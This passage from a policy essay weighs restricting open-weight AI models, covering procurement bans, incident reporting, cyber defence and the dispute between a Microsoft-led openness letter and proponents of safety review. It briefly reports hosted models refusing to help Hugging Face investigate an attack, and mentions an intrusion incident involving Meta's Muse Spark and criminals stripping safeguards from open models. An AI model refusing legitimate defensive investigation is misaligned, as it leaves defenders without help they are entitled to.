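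Governments have more control over what they buy. An agency can refuse a product that contains a prohibited model and require suppliers to declare which models they use. Deciding which models count as prohibited is difficult. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, which has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. A supplier may use a derivative without knowing where it came from. A ban based only on a model's country of origin would also exclude derivatives that others had made safer, while allowing equally dangerous models from other countries.

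Incident reporting can help officials decide whether to release the next version of a model. Meta disclosed Muse Spark's intrusion on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had opened version 1.1 to the public as a hosted model. If version 1.1 had been open-weight, people could have downloaded it during those weeks. A government could require developers to report serious incidents found in testing before they publish any weights. After release it would also need reports from hosting companies and users, although people using a model for crime won't report anything. Companies may fear bad publicity or lawsuits, so a reporting system needs clear deadlines and some protection for those who report promptly.

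Stronger cyber defences help against attacks that use AI models from any country. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence. Governments could also pay for fixes to widely used open-source software, whose maintainers often work for free. Attackers can still look for organisations that haven't installed a fix, and a ransom payment from one hospital may more than cover the cost of a hundred failed attempts on better-protected ones.

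### The dispute over restriction

More than 250 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the best-known defence of openness. The letter is dated 24 July, though CNAS dates it 27 July. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data and free them from depending on a single provider. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable tools. Relying on a few closed models is also risky, because a fault or break-in at one company could affect everyone. The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

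Many of these companies would profit from such a policy. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run the models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that summer that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack, which supports the argument about defenders, but Hugging Face also signed the letter. The signatories also compare open models with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. That comparison is weaker, because repairs to a model often fail to reach existing copies, and the signatories acknowledge that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

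MacCarthy makes the strongest case for restriction. Governments ban guns and child abuse material even though criminals still obtain them, because the bans reduce supply and give the police grounds to act. A ban on models that fail a safety review could push them out of ordinary use. Child abuse material is the better comparison, since people can copy it as easily as model weights. Fewer people would come across a banned model by chance, and companies would stop building on it. But unlike a gun or an abusive image, one remaining copy of a model could enable a single skilled group to attack thousands of victims.

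The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. His argument is most convincing when a model is already public. Banning GLM-5.3 now would take a useful tool from law-abiding American companies, and most serious criminals could still get it. Blocking a model before publication would be far more effective, because there would be no public copies to find.

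The United States can stop only developers under its control from publishing models. If it stopped American companies from publishing advanced models, people could still download Chinese ones. Stopping China's leading companies would have a larger immediate effect, since they make most of the best open models, but developers elsewhere could eventually catch up. Either measure would give defenders time to make repairs before someone else published a comparable model.

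Hedlin proposes that the United States make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, so that it doesn't leave the field to China. This could improve the models that honest users choose. It would do less to stop criminals, who could still download a Chinese model or remove the safeguards from an American one.

MacCarthy instead wants the United States to require foreign and domestic models to pass a safety review before entering its market, and to use that requirement in talks with China. The two governments have some common ground. China's draft treats AI that generates malicious code as a danger to "the common security of humanity", in the ministry's words, and in June the US government considered Anthropic's models dangerous enough to restrict. The two could agree to test for a few specific dangers before publication and to withhold any model that exceeded an agreed limit.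 Each would have to trust the other's tests or admit outside inspectors, and developers in other countries could still publish such models unless their governments joined the agreement.
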